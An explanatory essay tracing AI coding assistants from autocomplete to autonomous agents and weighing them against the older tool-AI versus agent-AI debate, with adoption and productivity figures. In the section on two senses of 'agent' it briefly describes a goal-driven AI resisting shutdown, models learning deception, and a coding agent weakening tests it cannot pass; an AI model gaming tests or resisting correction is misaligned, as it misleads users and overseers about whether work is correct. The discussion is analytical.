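# Coding Assistants from Autocomplete to Autonomous Agents: What They Show About the Usefulness of Tool AI

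## How programmers work and what the successive coding assistants do

AI coding assistants help people write software using large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used assistant, appeared in 2021 and completed lines that a programmer had started. By 2025, a programmer could give an assistant a written task and come back later to a finished change. Did the largest gains along the way require systems that act, or only better help for a person who acts? This is a version of an older dispute over tool AI, which presents answers or suggestions while a person decides and acts, and agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions itself. Answering the question takes some knowledge of how programmers work, because the assistants differ mainly in how much of that work they take over.

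### From a line of code to a release

Programmers write code in plain text files, usually in an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor that also checks for errors and helps trace them. Unlike most writing, code can be tested immediately by running it. Many projects therefore keep tests alongside the main code, which are small programs that each run one part of the software and report whether the result is as expected.

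*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 developers, describes the usual path from there. The programmer bundles related changes, adds a short description and saves the bundle as a commit, which anyone can later reverse. The project's files and their history are kept in a repository, often on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. Someone reports a fault or requests a feature by opening an issue. A developer takes the issue and works on a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished changes don't affect anyone else's work. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which tells the others that the changes are ready for review. They read the changes, may ask for corrections, and merge them into the main code. From time to time, the project packages the main code as a release,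 with a version number and a list of changes.

Demirer and colleagues divide what programmers produce into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Moving up each layer takes additional work, because somebody must decide which changes belong together, whether they are correct and whether the whole is ready to ship. A tool that speeds up the typing of lines doesn't reduce this work, so the layer at which an assistant enters matters a good deal.

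This section uses a small invented bug to compare the assistants. An online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros has to pay for delivery. The checkout code tests for "more than 50" when it should test for "50 or more", so the fix is one character. But the code that prints invoices has the same mistake, and an existing test checks that the checkout and invoice totals match. The test passes while both are wrong and fails if the programmer corrects only the checkout.

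| Assistant | Who chooses the next step | Who runs the code | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer, one suggestion at a time |
| Chat assistant | The programmer, with advice from the model | The programmer | The programmer |
| Supervised agent | The model, while the programmer can interrupt | The agent, in some settings only after approval | The agent runs the tests; the programmer follows the changes as they come |
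| Autonomous agent | The model | The agent, on a remote machine | The agent runs the tests; people review the finished pull request |

### Autocomplete and chat

GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot used the code around the cursor to suggest whole lines or functions. It ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on a large body of public source code. GitHub released Copilot to all developers on 21 June 2022, at 10 dollars a month (GitHub, 2022).

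With autocomplete, the programmer in the shop example has to find the delivery rule on her own. When she deletes the faulty comparison, Copilot proposes a new line, which she can accept, alter or ignore. She types the name of a new test for an order of exactly 50 euros, and Copilot may well supply the rest. Then she runs the tests, sees the invoice test fail, works out why and looks for the second mistake. Copilot helps her, but only at the cursor, after she has decided what to write and where.

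Chat reached programmers with ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first sample conversation in OpenAI's launch post (2022), a user pastes a fragment of code and asks why it does not work. The model replies that it cannot tell without more context and asks whether this is all the code. The user answers that it is only a part and that an error never surfaces. The model then suggests that the program never closes a certain channel (which passes messages between parts of a program), offers a line to close it, and asks what happens when the user runs the code.

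The suggestion was wrong. The pasted fragment already closed the channel, and the new line misspelt the channel's name, so the program would not have compiled. Anyone who tried the line would have found this out within seconds, but only the user could try it.

In that exchange, the model had access to too little of the project and could not run anything. Product makers addressed the lack of context first. Demirer and colleagues date the arrival of chat inside the editor to September 2023, in Copilot and in Cursor, a rival editor with AI features. They note that this gave the chatbot direct access to the project's code. GitHub made Copilot Chat, by then running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, generally available on 29 December 2023 (GitHub, 2023).

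The shop's programmer can now ask the chat assistant why customers pay for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, and get an explanation and a corrected function. She puts the function in place, runs the tests, copies the failure message from the invoice test into the chat, gets a second correction and runs the tests again. This is already a cycle of trial and error, in which she carries out every step between the assistant's answers.

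Copilot Edits, which GitHub announced in October 2024, went a little further without closing that cycle. As GitHub described it at its general release in February 2025, the programmer names a set of files and describes a change, and Copilot writes proposed edits into all of them. The programmer still accepts or rejects each edit and runs the result. Copilot Edits shows that a model can change many files at once and still serve as an adviser.

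### The agent loop

An agent closes the cycle with a fairly simple program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's version works. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

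The model still produces only text, as it did in the chat window. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model. *How Claude Code works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this division as "models that reason and tools that act". Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, rather than following a sequence written in advance.

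One limit of the method is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because every tool result lengthens the prompt. Bolin notes that a single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can exhaust the window, so the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may get lost. Another limit is that the model decides when to stop. In the ordinary case described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. If Claude wrongly judges the task complete, the programmer gets unfinished work that looks finished.

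### Supervised and autonomous agents

Supervised agents came to the main products in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues call them sync agents because the developer and the agent work at the same time. Copilot's agent mode went into preview on 6 February, according to a post by GitHub's chief executive in TestingCatalog's *New agent mode in GitHub Copilot lets developers delegate coding tasks* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who logs such releases, recorded the preview of Claude Code on 24 February and highlighted its combination of editing code and running the code's tests. OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, followed in April.

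In the shop, the programmer now types one sentence, "Orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, so fix this and add a test." The agent searches for the delivery rule, corrects it, writes the test and runs all the tests. The invoice test fails, the model receives the error message, and the agent finds the second mistake in the next steps. The programmer watches, stops the agent if it strays from the task, and reads the changes before she commits them. When GitHub introduced agent mode, it advertised that users would no longer have to copy from the terminal (the window where commands run) back into the chat. In the preview, Copilot still suggested terminal commands and asked the user to run them.

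Two programmers using the same agent may supervise it to very different degrees, depending on its settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and each command. A looser mode lets it edit files and run common file commands without asking. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automatic check, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the programmer answers far fewer questions. According to Anthropic, recent versions start in auto mode.

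Autonomous agents, which Demirer and colleagues call async agents, moved the work off the programmer's screen. On 16 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented a research preview of an agent that runs in the cloud and can work on many tasks in parallel. Three days later GitHub (2025) put its Copilot coding agent into public preview, and on 25 September it opened the agent to all paying subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

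Here somebody assigns the shop's issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague. As GitHub described it at launch, the agent starts a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, analyses the code and saves its changes as commits to a draft pull request. It runs the project's tests before it submits, then asks for a review. The programmer doesn't return to the delivery bug until then, when she has both corrections and the new test to review. She can merge them, or leave a comment and let the agent try again.

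GitHub also restricted the agent. By default, it can change only branches it created and reach only a short list of internet addresses. The developer who requested the work cannot approve the pull request, so in a project that requires reviews, a second person has to check it. GitHub, which sells the agent, made the modest claim that it excelled at "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". Where the tests are poor, the agent has little to help it find and correct its mistakes.

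Demirer and colleagues build these differences into their model of software production. Autocomplete works at the lowest layer, making the programmer's own typing more productive. Supervised agents produce lines and files that the programmer reviews, and give some help with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. In the model, none of these tools helps with projects or releases. This simplifies what the tools did when the paper was written, but it shows where human work remained.

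### One product, several modes

The four kinds are ways of working, and product names do not correspond to them. Copilot offers completion, chat, agent mode and the autonomous coding agent under one brand. The name "Codex" is more confusing because its meaning has changed. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) explained that the name had belonged to the 2021 model behind Copilot and now meant a cloud agent. By January 2026, Bolin was using it for a family with a command-line version, a cloud version and an editor extension. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the line between supervised and autonomous use has blurred, since the same developer can steer Codex or Claude Code through small steps and later give it a whole feature.

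Researchers draw the line between assistants and agents in different places. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) distinguish early Copilot and Cursor, which offered suggestions for developers to accept, modify or reject, from agents that contribute whole pull requests. They say the two differ in autonomy, scope, planning and form of interaction. But they detect earlier use of AI editors from configuration files for Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, and all three tools had agent features by the time of the study. A project they count as using editor assistance may therefore already have been running supervised agents.

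### Four changes that came together

Four things changed between the Copilot of 2021 and the agents of 2025 and 2026: the ability of the model, its access to the project and its tests, the agent loop, and the amount of human supervision. Companies tended to change several of these at once. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announces both a new model, which Anthropic called its most intelligent to date, and the agent that ran on it. OpenAI linked model and agent more closely. Tsai (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, quotes the company as saying that it trained the model behind its cloud agent on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so that the model could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Removing the loop to measure its value would therefore test the model under conditions for which OpenAI did not train it.

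The model, its access, the loop and the degree of supervision can still each change without the others. For example, chat in the editor widened the model's access in 2023 without adding a loop. A Claude Code user can swap one model for another inside the same loop, or change the degree of supervision with a keystroke.

The delivery bug shows how differently the four would help. A more able model, still confined to a chat window, might have warned that invoices often repeat such rules, which would have saved the programmer a round of work. The older model, with access to the whole project, could have seen the invoice code when she asked. The loop lets even a middling model try again after the invoice test fails, provided the project has such a test and the model can interpret the failure message. Less supervision frees the programmer's afternoon or lets her start five repairs at once, but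 it doesn't improve the repair itself and leaves her more to review at the end.

To the programmer, all four changes look like the same gain, because each reduces the time she spends on the bug. Yet they bear on the opening question in different ways. A better model and wider access to the project would improve an adviser as well as an agent. The loop is harder to classify, since Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan but does not edit the source files. Only the reduction in supervision is clearly specific to systems that act. A comparison of programmers who used chat in 2023 with programmers who used agents in 2025 varies all four at once, so it cannot show how much of any difference is due to the agents' freedom to act.

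## What the arguments for tool AI and agent AI predict about coding

The dispute over tool AI is older than any of these products and began as an argument about safety. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), which studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent.

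### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Drivers can change the settings if they dislike the route, and they still have to do the driving themselves. Karnofsky argued that the program does not maximise any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone.

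He then gave a more general definition of tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then presents the calculation, with the likely consequences and the main alternatives, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, and so leave the execution out, in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as well have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each.

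Karnofsky concluded that a tool AGI could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and that tools should be the default picture of how AGI would work. If agents took over the market, that would be evidence against the second claim, but the first could still be true, because tools might still have been able to deliver most of the benefit.

He had already heard the objection that good answers require fresh data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that a tool could work from fixed data, perhaps with a few safe ways of fetching more, and otherwise recommend what to collect and why. He added that people could stop reviewing particular steps as they gained confidence in them. Others had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought this called for security measures against reckless developers. A commenter under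 the repost expected ordinary demand to be enough to make developers build agents, and predicted that "tools won't remain mere tools for long", citing automatic cars and trading algorithms.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He complained that a program that only shows people plans sounds simple in English but is much harder to specify. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that not even Google Maps checks every route. On hard problems a planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends partly on what the search finds easily. A planner that beat human experts might also have to invent methods and write its own code. Finding a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, for example, took people about 30 years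 of mathematics and programming.

Explaining the answer is also difficult. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. The designers could require plans that users understand, but then the program is optimising people's beliefs and may find misleading ways to do it. This matters less for code, because a programmer can run a suggested function without knowing how the model arrived at it. But tests check only what somebody thought to check. In the shop with the delivery bug, the invoice test passed even though the checkout and the invoices were both wrong.

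Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest. He thought human advice usually adds too little to justify the time and effort of getting it. The exceptions, such as chess programs that take human advice, occur mainly where people can still do something the machine can't. If he is right, programmers will keep approving a coding assistant's steps only as long as doing so catches enough mistakes to be worth the wait.

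### Gwern's economic claim

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer and independent researcher Gwern Branwen goes further and makes two claims that need different evidence. The economic claim is that agents are faster and cheaper because no person has to approve each action. The capability claim is that agents also become more intelligent because they can choose their own computations, data and experiments.

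The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. No matter how large s is, this speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so improving the software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

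Suppose, for example, that fixing a bug takes 60 minutes: 30 while the model works, 20 while the programmer copies code and steers the model, and 10 while she reviews the result. An agent that saves her the 20 minutes of copying and steering makes the fix 1.5 times faster. If a new model works ten times as fast, the fix takes 33 minutes without the agent and 13 with it, so the same saving makes it about 2.5 times faster. This is why Gwern expects the pressure to remove people to grow as AI improves. The pressure also shifts to her review, which now takes 10 of the remaining 13 minutes.

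The figures depend on the assumption that the agent does equally good work alone. Gwern's argument does not, since he thinks a large enough saving in money or time may justify an AI that is worse in many respects. He adds that people's contribution may shrink until it does harm. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. However, chess has a fixed definition of winning, while much of a programmer's work is finding out what the software should do.

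### Gwern's capability claim

Gwern supports the capability claim with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only give its answer, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better where action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from exploring. A real coding agent may not meet these conditions. If it keeps editing after it has found the right correction, it can do worse than a single good suggestion.

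The rest of his argument explains why action should help so often. A learner can already predict most examples and learns little from them, so one that picks its own examples needs far fewer. On a simple problem, the number it needs to bring its error down to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Programmers see a similar effect when they search for a bug that entered somewhere in the last 1,000 commits. Testing the commits in order may take hundreds of tests, but testing the middle one and discarding half the range each time takes about ten.

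Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which he counts as tool AI. It then played against itself, explored positions that never came up in those games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern concedes that agent AIs are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, but he expects them to beat tool AIs in the long run, as computers improve and tasks get harder.

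He counts many things as action, though, including attention (the mechanism by which a neural network concentrates on parts of its input), the choice of training examples, and the automatic design of new networks. Attention is a standard part of language models, so by this count the autocomplete of 2021 was already partly an agent. For coding, it helps to separate action during training from action during use. A company could put a model like the one behind OpenAI's cloud agent in a chat window, where it would be a tool, even though much of its ability came from earlier practice as an agent.

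In use, an agent's claimed advantage in capability comes largely from running experiments. A chat assistant can also name the next commit to test, and the programmer can run the test and report the result. After ten rounds she has the same answer an agent would have found. But nobody would do this for hundreds of rounds, so an agent that runs hundreds of commands may solve problems that a chat assistant never would in practice. The agent's ease of acting then makes it more capable, so Gwern's two claims are hard to separate.

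### Drexler's services under human direction

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Drexler therefore rejected the choice between a passive adviser and a general agent. Some services develop new ones by interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, asking for clarification, and building and testing systems. In his account, agents are one kind of product, and progress comes from the whole development process, without any single agent having to rewrite itself.

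Drexler's design for AI-assisted engineering looks much like a coding agent. A conversational layer takes in the client's wishes, a second layer turns them into technical specifications, and a core process repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Drexler accepts this kind of loop, but he differs from Gwern on the value of the people around it. Finding out what people want is part of developing an application, so Drexler calls human oversight "a source of value". He grants that speed favours automatic control of tactical decisions, as in missile guidance and trading. But he argues that people have time to choose in strategic decisions, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

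Whether to run a test is a tactical decision in this sense, and whether the shop should offer free delivery at all is a strategic one. Many programming decisions lie in between, such as whether the agent should correct the delivery rule in two places or move it into one shared function. Drexler's distinction leaves unclear who should make these decisions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that his model still fitted fairly well, although he had expected specialised systems and a single language model could now translate, summarise and write code. He also thought language models showed that a system can learn a great deal without acting. This counts against a sweeping version of Gwern's capability claim, though OpenAI's later use of reinforcement learning for its coding agent supports the claim. Drexler also conceded that general agents looked easier to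 build than he had expected, and he predicted that people would build them even though he thought AI services had reduced their value.

### Three predictions

None of the four was writing about coding assistants, but their arguments imply different answers to three questions. Does the same model solve more tasks when it runs in a loop? Does less supervision bring larger gains? And do programmers move from tools to agents?

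| Argument | The same model gets a loop | People supervise less | What programmers come to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools are useful enough | Modest gain, since a person can carry out the suggested steps | Modest gain | Mainly tools |
| Gwern: economic claim | No clear prediction | Large gain, which grows as models get faster | Agents, even if their work is somewhat worse |
| Gwern: capability claim | More tasks solved | Gain where approvals had limited the number of experiments | Agents, because their work is better |
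| Drexler: services under human direction | More tasks solved | Gain in routine steps, loss where people stop guiding the design | Agents for bounded tasks, with people directing them |

Benchmarks that run the same model with and without a loop test the capability claim most directly, but the comparison has to be fair to the tool. An agent uses more computation than a single answer does, so the tool should get several attempts that together use as much computation as the agent. It should arguably also get a person who runs the code and reports back. A benchmark that allows one answer and no feedback tests something weaker than the chat assistant of 2023, whose user could ask for more answers and tell it what happened when the code ran.

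A researcher testing the effect of supervision has to count all the human time, including time spent reviewing and repairing the agent's work. An agent that saves 20 minutes of steering but adds 30 minutes of review takes up 10 more minutes of human time. Such a result would show that Gwern's exception for agents "considerably worse" than tools applied to coding at the time, so it would not quite refute the economic claim.

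Market evidence is the hardest to interpret, because people switch tools for many reasons. Suppose a chat assistant and an agent lead the shop's programmer to the same correction in the same time, but the agent spares her from copying failure messages back and forth. She will probably choose the agent. Her choice fits the economic claim, since her attention is valuable and the agent uses less of it. But it isn't evidence for the capability claim, which would require the agent to find better corrections or solve problems that the chat assistant could not. Gwern expects people to accept inferior agents if the saving is large enough, so he can't use the popularity of agents to measure their ability.

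Convenience is fairly weak support even for the economic claim. Gwern predicted that users of agents would outcompete users of tools, but a programmer who is just less bored may produce no more than before. Prices and product decisions can also shift a market without any difference in output.

### Two senses of "agent"

The 2012 debate was about systems that pursue a goal in the world and might deceive or resist people who get in the way. Companies that sell coding agents use "agent" to mean a model that runs commands in a loop. A system can act without having a goal of its own, but Karnofsky's definition of an agent combines the two, because his agent executes actions in order to maximise a parameter.

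A coding agent counts as an agent if the test is whether it executes actions itself, but programmers can easily turn it back into a tool. The harness around the model can display each command and wait for approval, as Claude Code does in its manual mode. An autonomous agent falls somewhere in between, because it executes hundreds of steps on its own copy of the code but, from the shop's point of view, only proposes a change. Karnofsky might have accepted this arrangement as a tool, since he allowed his tool some safe ways of gathering data and expected people to relax their review as they gained confidence. If the same agent can merge its changes and release them to customers, it no longer fits his description of a tool.

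Whether it pursues a goal in the 2012 sense is harder to tell. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 thread on LessWrong, the forum that had hosted the original debate, one participant returned to an older illustration of the danger. In it, a broom ordered to fill a cauldron maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, so it floods the room and has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The participant observed that ChatGPT mostly interprets requests with common sense, and expected a robot running on a similar model to fill the cauldron and stop. Another replied that a model trained on human text might learn deception from it and deceive people without being told to.

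Both points apply to coding agents. The shop's agent probably won't rewrite the whole website to make sure delivery is free. But if training has rewarded a model for passing tests, it may have learned to weaken a test when it can't fix the code. That would meet its training target at the user's expense.

Whether a system counts as a tool or an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Gwern suggests that even Google Maps may be a "secret agent", since Google presumably experiments on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and the routes it recommends change how people drive. By that reasoning, an autocomplete tool could be part of an agent if its maker tuned it to increase the number of suggestions that programmers accept. The three predictions depend only on who executes the steps. Karnofsky's safety argument, however, depends on goals, and we can learn little about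 those from evidence about productivity.

### Who predicted better?

Karnofsky was among the first to revise his position. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), an essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about the risks, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. He changed his view as he got to know the field. His revision concerned the experts' reasons and left open how useful tools would be.

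*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 April 2023, asked readers how the predictions had fared after 11 years. JP Addison replied the next day that both sides had been "fairly wrong". He said AI had become more general than the tool camp would have predicted but was still "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency. He still thought agents would probably come. Habryka and RobertM also replied that day. Habryka objected that these models predict humans, who are fairly agentic. RobertM thought the distinction itself was confused, since any system able to produce plans that steer the world is dangerous whether or not it executes them.

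In the LessWrong thread, also from 2023, one answer credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning. The reason given was that people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could because of the economic value. This is evidence for the economic claim but leaves the capability claim open.

Everyone who gave these answers did so before chat had reached the main code editors and nearly two years before supervised agents did, so they judged the dispute largely by ChatGPT and GPT-4. On 10 April, Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed a test of his own view. He would consider himself very wrong if, in five more years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, unless the cause was coordination to slow agents down. His deadline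 is April 2028, but coding agents already make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, which rules that outcome out. However, the test covers only whether agents would arrive, not whether they were needed, and a programmer with a good enough adviser might have done much of the same work.

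## How much code the assistants wrote

From summer 2021 until early 2025, most programmers who used AI used it as an adviser, through completion and later chat. The companies that built the completion tools published two main measures of their use. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, and the code share is the share of new code that came from the tool.

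### Completion at GitHub, Meta and Google

According to GitHub's product page for Copilot in December 2022, developers accepted 26% of its suggestions. GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023) put the rate at nearly 30% for 934,533 users during Copilot's first year on sale. The rate was 31.9% among less active developers and 26.2% among the most experienced, as ITPro reported in *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*.

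GitHub's code shares are harder to interpret. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) announced that Copilot generated an average of 46% of a developer's code, and 61% in Java. The figure for June 2022 was "more than 27% of developers’ code files", which may not measure the same thing. Four months after the announcement, GitHub explained that the 46% covered only files where Copilot was enabled, so it excludes code written in other files. However, a chart in another GitHub post from the day of the announcement gave the figure as "up to 46% of all code".

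*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) gives more precise measurements for CodeCompose, an internal completion tool that Meta finished rolling out in spring 2023. About 16,000 developers saw 4.5 million suggestions and accepted 22% of them, or roughly 60 each. Suggestions counted only if they stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Accepted suggestions made up 8% of the characters that developers entered, excluding large pastes and reorganisations of existing code.

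Google's internal completion tool started from a lower share. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, July 2022) reported that it supplied about 3% of new code, measured in characters, among more than 10,000 developers. The developers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that by June 2024 the acceptance rate was 37% and the tool's share of code was 50%.

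The share of Google's code written by its assistant grew about sixteenfold, while the acceptance rate of its suggestions rose by half at most. The share also depends on how many suggestions the tool shows and how long they are. In 2022, accepted single-line suggestions averaged 21 characters and made up 2.6% of new code, that is, about one acceptance for every 800 characters of it. The acceptance rate is partly a design decision, because tool makers can raise it by showing fewer suggestions. GitHub added a small model to Copilot that holds back suggestions the user probably doesn't want, and Chandra and Tabachnyk set target acceptance rates to balance the value of suggestions against the effort of reviewing them.

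These code shares also leave out most of the code that came from chat. Programmers usually paste in a chatbot's code, and Google excludes all pasted code from its calculation, while Meta excludes large pastes. To count code from chat, researchers had to look at the code itself.

### The study in *Science*

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, whichever tool had written them. A function is a named block of code that does one job.

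The researchers trained the classifier on functions of known origin. For the human examples, they took functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and added some later ones because programming styles change. For the AI examples, they asked one language model to describe each human function in English and a second model to write a function from the description. Because the AI versions did much the same jobs as the human ones, the classifier had to find differences in how the code was written. An existing model, GraphCodeBERT, converted each function into a list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and the way data moves through it. The classifier learned to separate human from AI code using these numbers.

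The classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions that were not in its training data. This means that, given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the first as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. It performed somewhat worse on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

The researchers then collected 31 million commits made to open-source Python projects on GitHub from 2019 through 2024. The commits were by 100,097 developers from the US and about 60,000 from China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The researchers extracted 5 million functions from these commits.

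By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US. The share was 23% to 24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and lower still in China and Russia. The US share had risen steeply after the launches of Copilot and ChatGPT. The data stop just before supervised agents reached the main products, so nearly all of this code must have come from completion and chat tools, which only advised the programmer.

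Output changed much less. The researchers compared each developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected all developers at the same time. Moving from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was about the same for commits that changed several files and for commits that added new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code.

Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. But the increase in commits came entirely from senior developers, for whom 29% AI use was associated with 6.2% more commits. The researchers found no statistically significant change among early-career developers. They suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI code and spot its mistakes.

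The 3.6% is an uncertain estimate. Developers chose whether and when to use AI, so a developer may have turned to it in a quarter when she was starting a new project and would have made more commits anyway, which would make the estimate too high. Classification errors make it too low, because they blur the differences in AI use that the comparison relies on, and the researchers' estimates rise substantially when they correct for this. They also point out that experiments with coding assistants have mostly found larger effects. But even if the true effect were twice as large, it would be about 7%, a quarter of the AI share.

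The researchers estimate the value of AI coding from the 3.6% increase in output. They put US spending on coding labour at 637 to 1,063 billion dollars a year, which makes the gain 23 to 38 billion. Using the 29% share instead would give a figure about eight times as large. The researchers assume that the additional commits are worth as much as the others, but they did not measure the quality of the code.

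### The agent period

Google continued to publish the share of its new code written by AI as agents spread. In October 2024, Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. On 22 April 2026, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, gave the share as 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. He said Google was shifting to "truly agentic workflows", but he did not divide the 75% between agents and other tools. Better completion and more use of chat may account for a good part of the rise.

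The change was more abrupt at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. But engineers there were already copying snippets from chatbots before then. If the count goes by who submitted the code, those snippets would be counted as human work, and part of the jump reflects better record-keeping.

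Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If both figures count the same lines, Claude wrote at least 6.4 times the 2024 daily amount and people wrote at most 1.6 times that amount, which could be more than they wrote before. Most of Claude's code was therefore in addition to what engineers used to produce. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high.

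Anthropic dates the first rise in merged code to 2025, when Claude began to run code rather than only suggest it. The timing is consistent with a gain from the agent loop, but better models also came out over the same period.

On public GitHub, the agents' share was much smaller. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), a February 2026 article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Claude Code's share of public commits at 4% and forecast more than 20% by the end of the year. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, looked at the 600 most recent public pull requests in late August and found signs of an agent in 21%. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 18% to 24%. The figure also covers every agent and counts pull requests rather than commits, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code is likely to reach the forecast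 share.

Such counts depend on agents signing their work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* treats every count as a minimum and warns that large counts can vary by 30 to 40% between runs. It can count the pull requests opened by a company's cloud service, but not the work that company's agent does on a programmer's own computer. Commits also vary in size. Replit's agent saves one after each prompt, so it can produce ten where a programmer might make one.

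### Shares of different things

| Tool or group, and date | AI share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google completion, July 2022 | About 3% | Characters of new code | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| Copilot, February 2023 | 46% | Code in files where Copilot was enabled | GitHub |
| CodeCompose, spring 2023 | 8% | Characters entered, without large pastes | Murali and colleagues |
| Google completion, June 2024 | 50% | Characters typed or accepted, without pastes | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
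| All AI at Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | "All new code", unit not given | Pichai |
| US developers, end of 2024 | 29% | Functions in open-source Python projects | Daniotti and colleagues |
| All AI at Google, April 2026 | 75% | "All new code", unit not given | Pichai |
| Claude at Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code | Anthropic |

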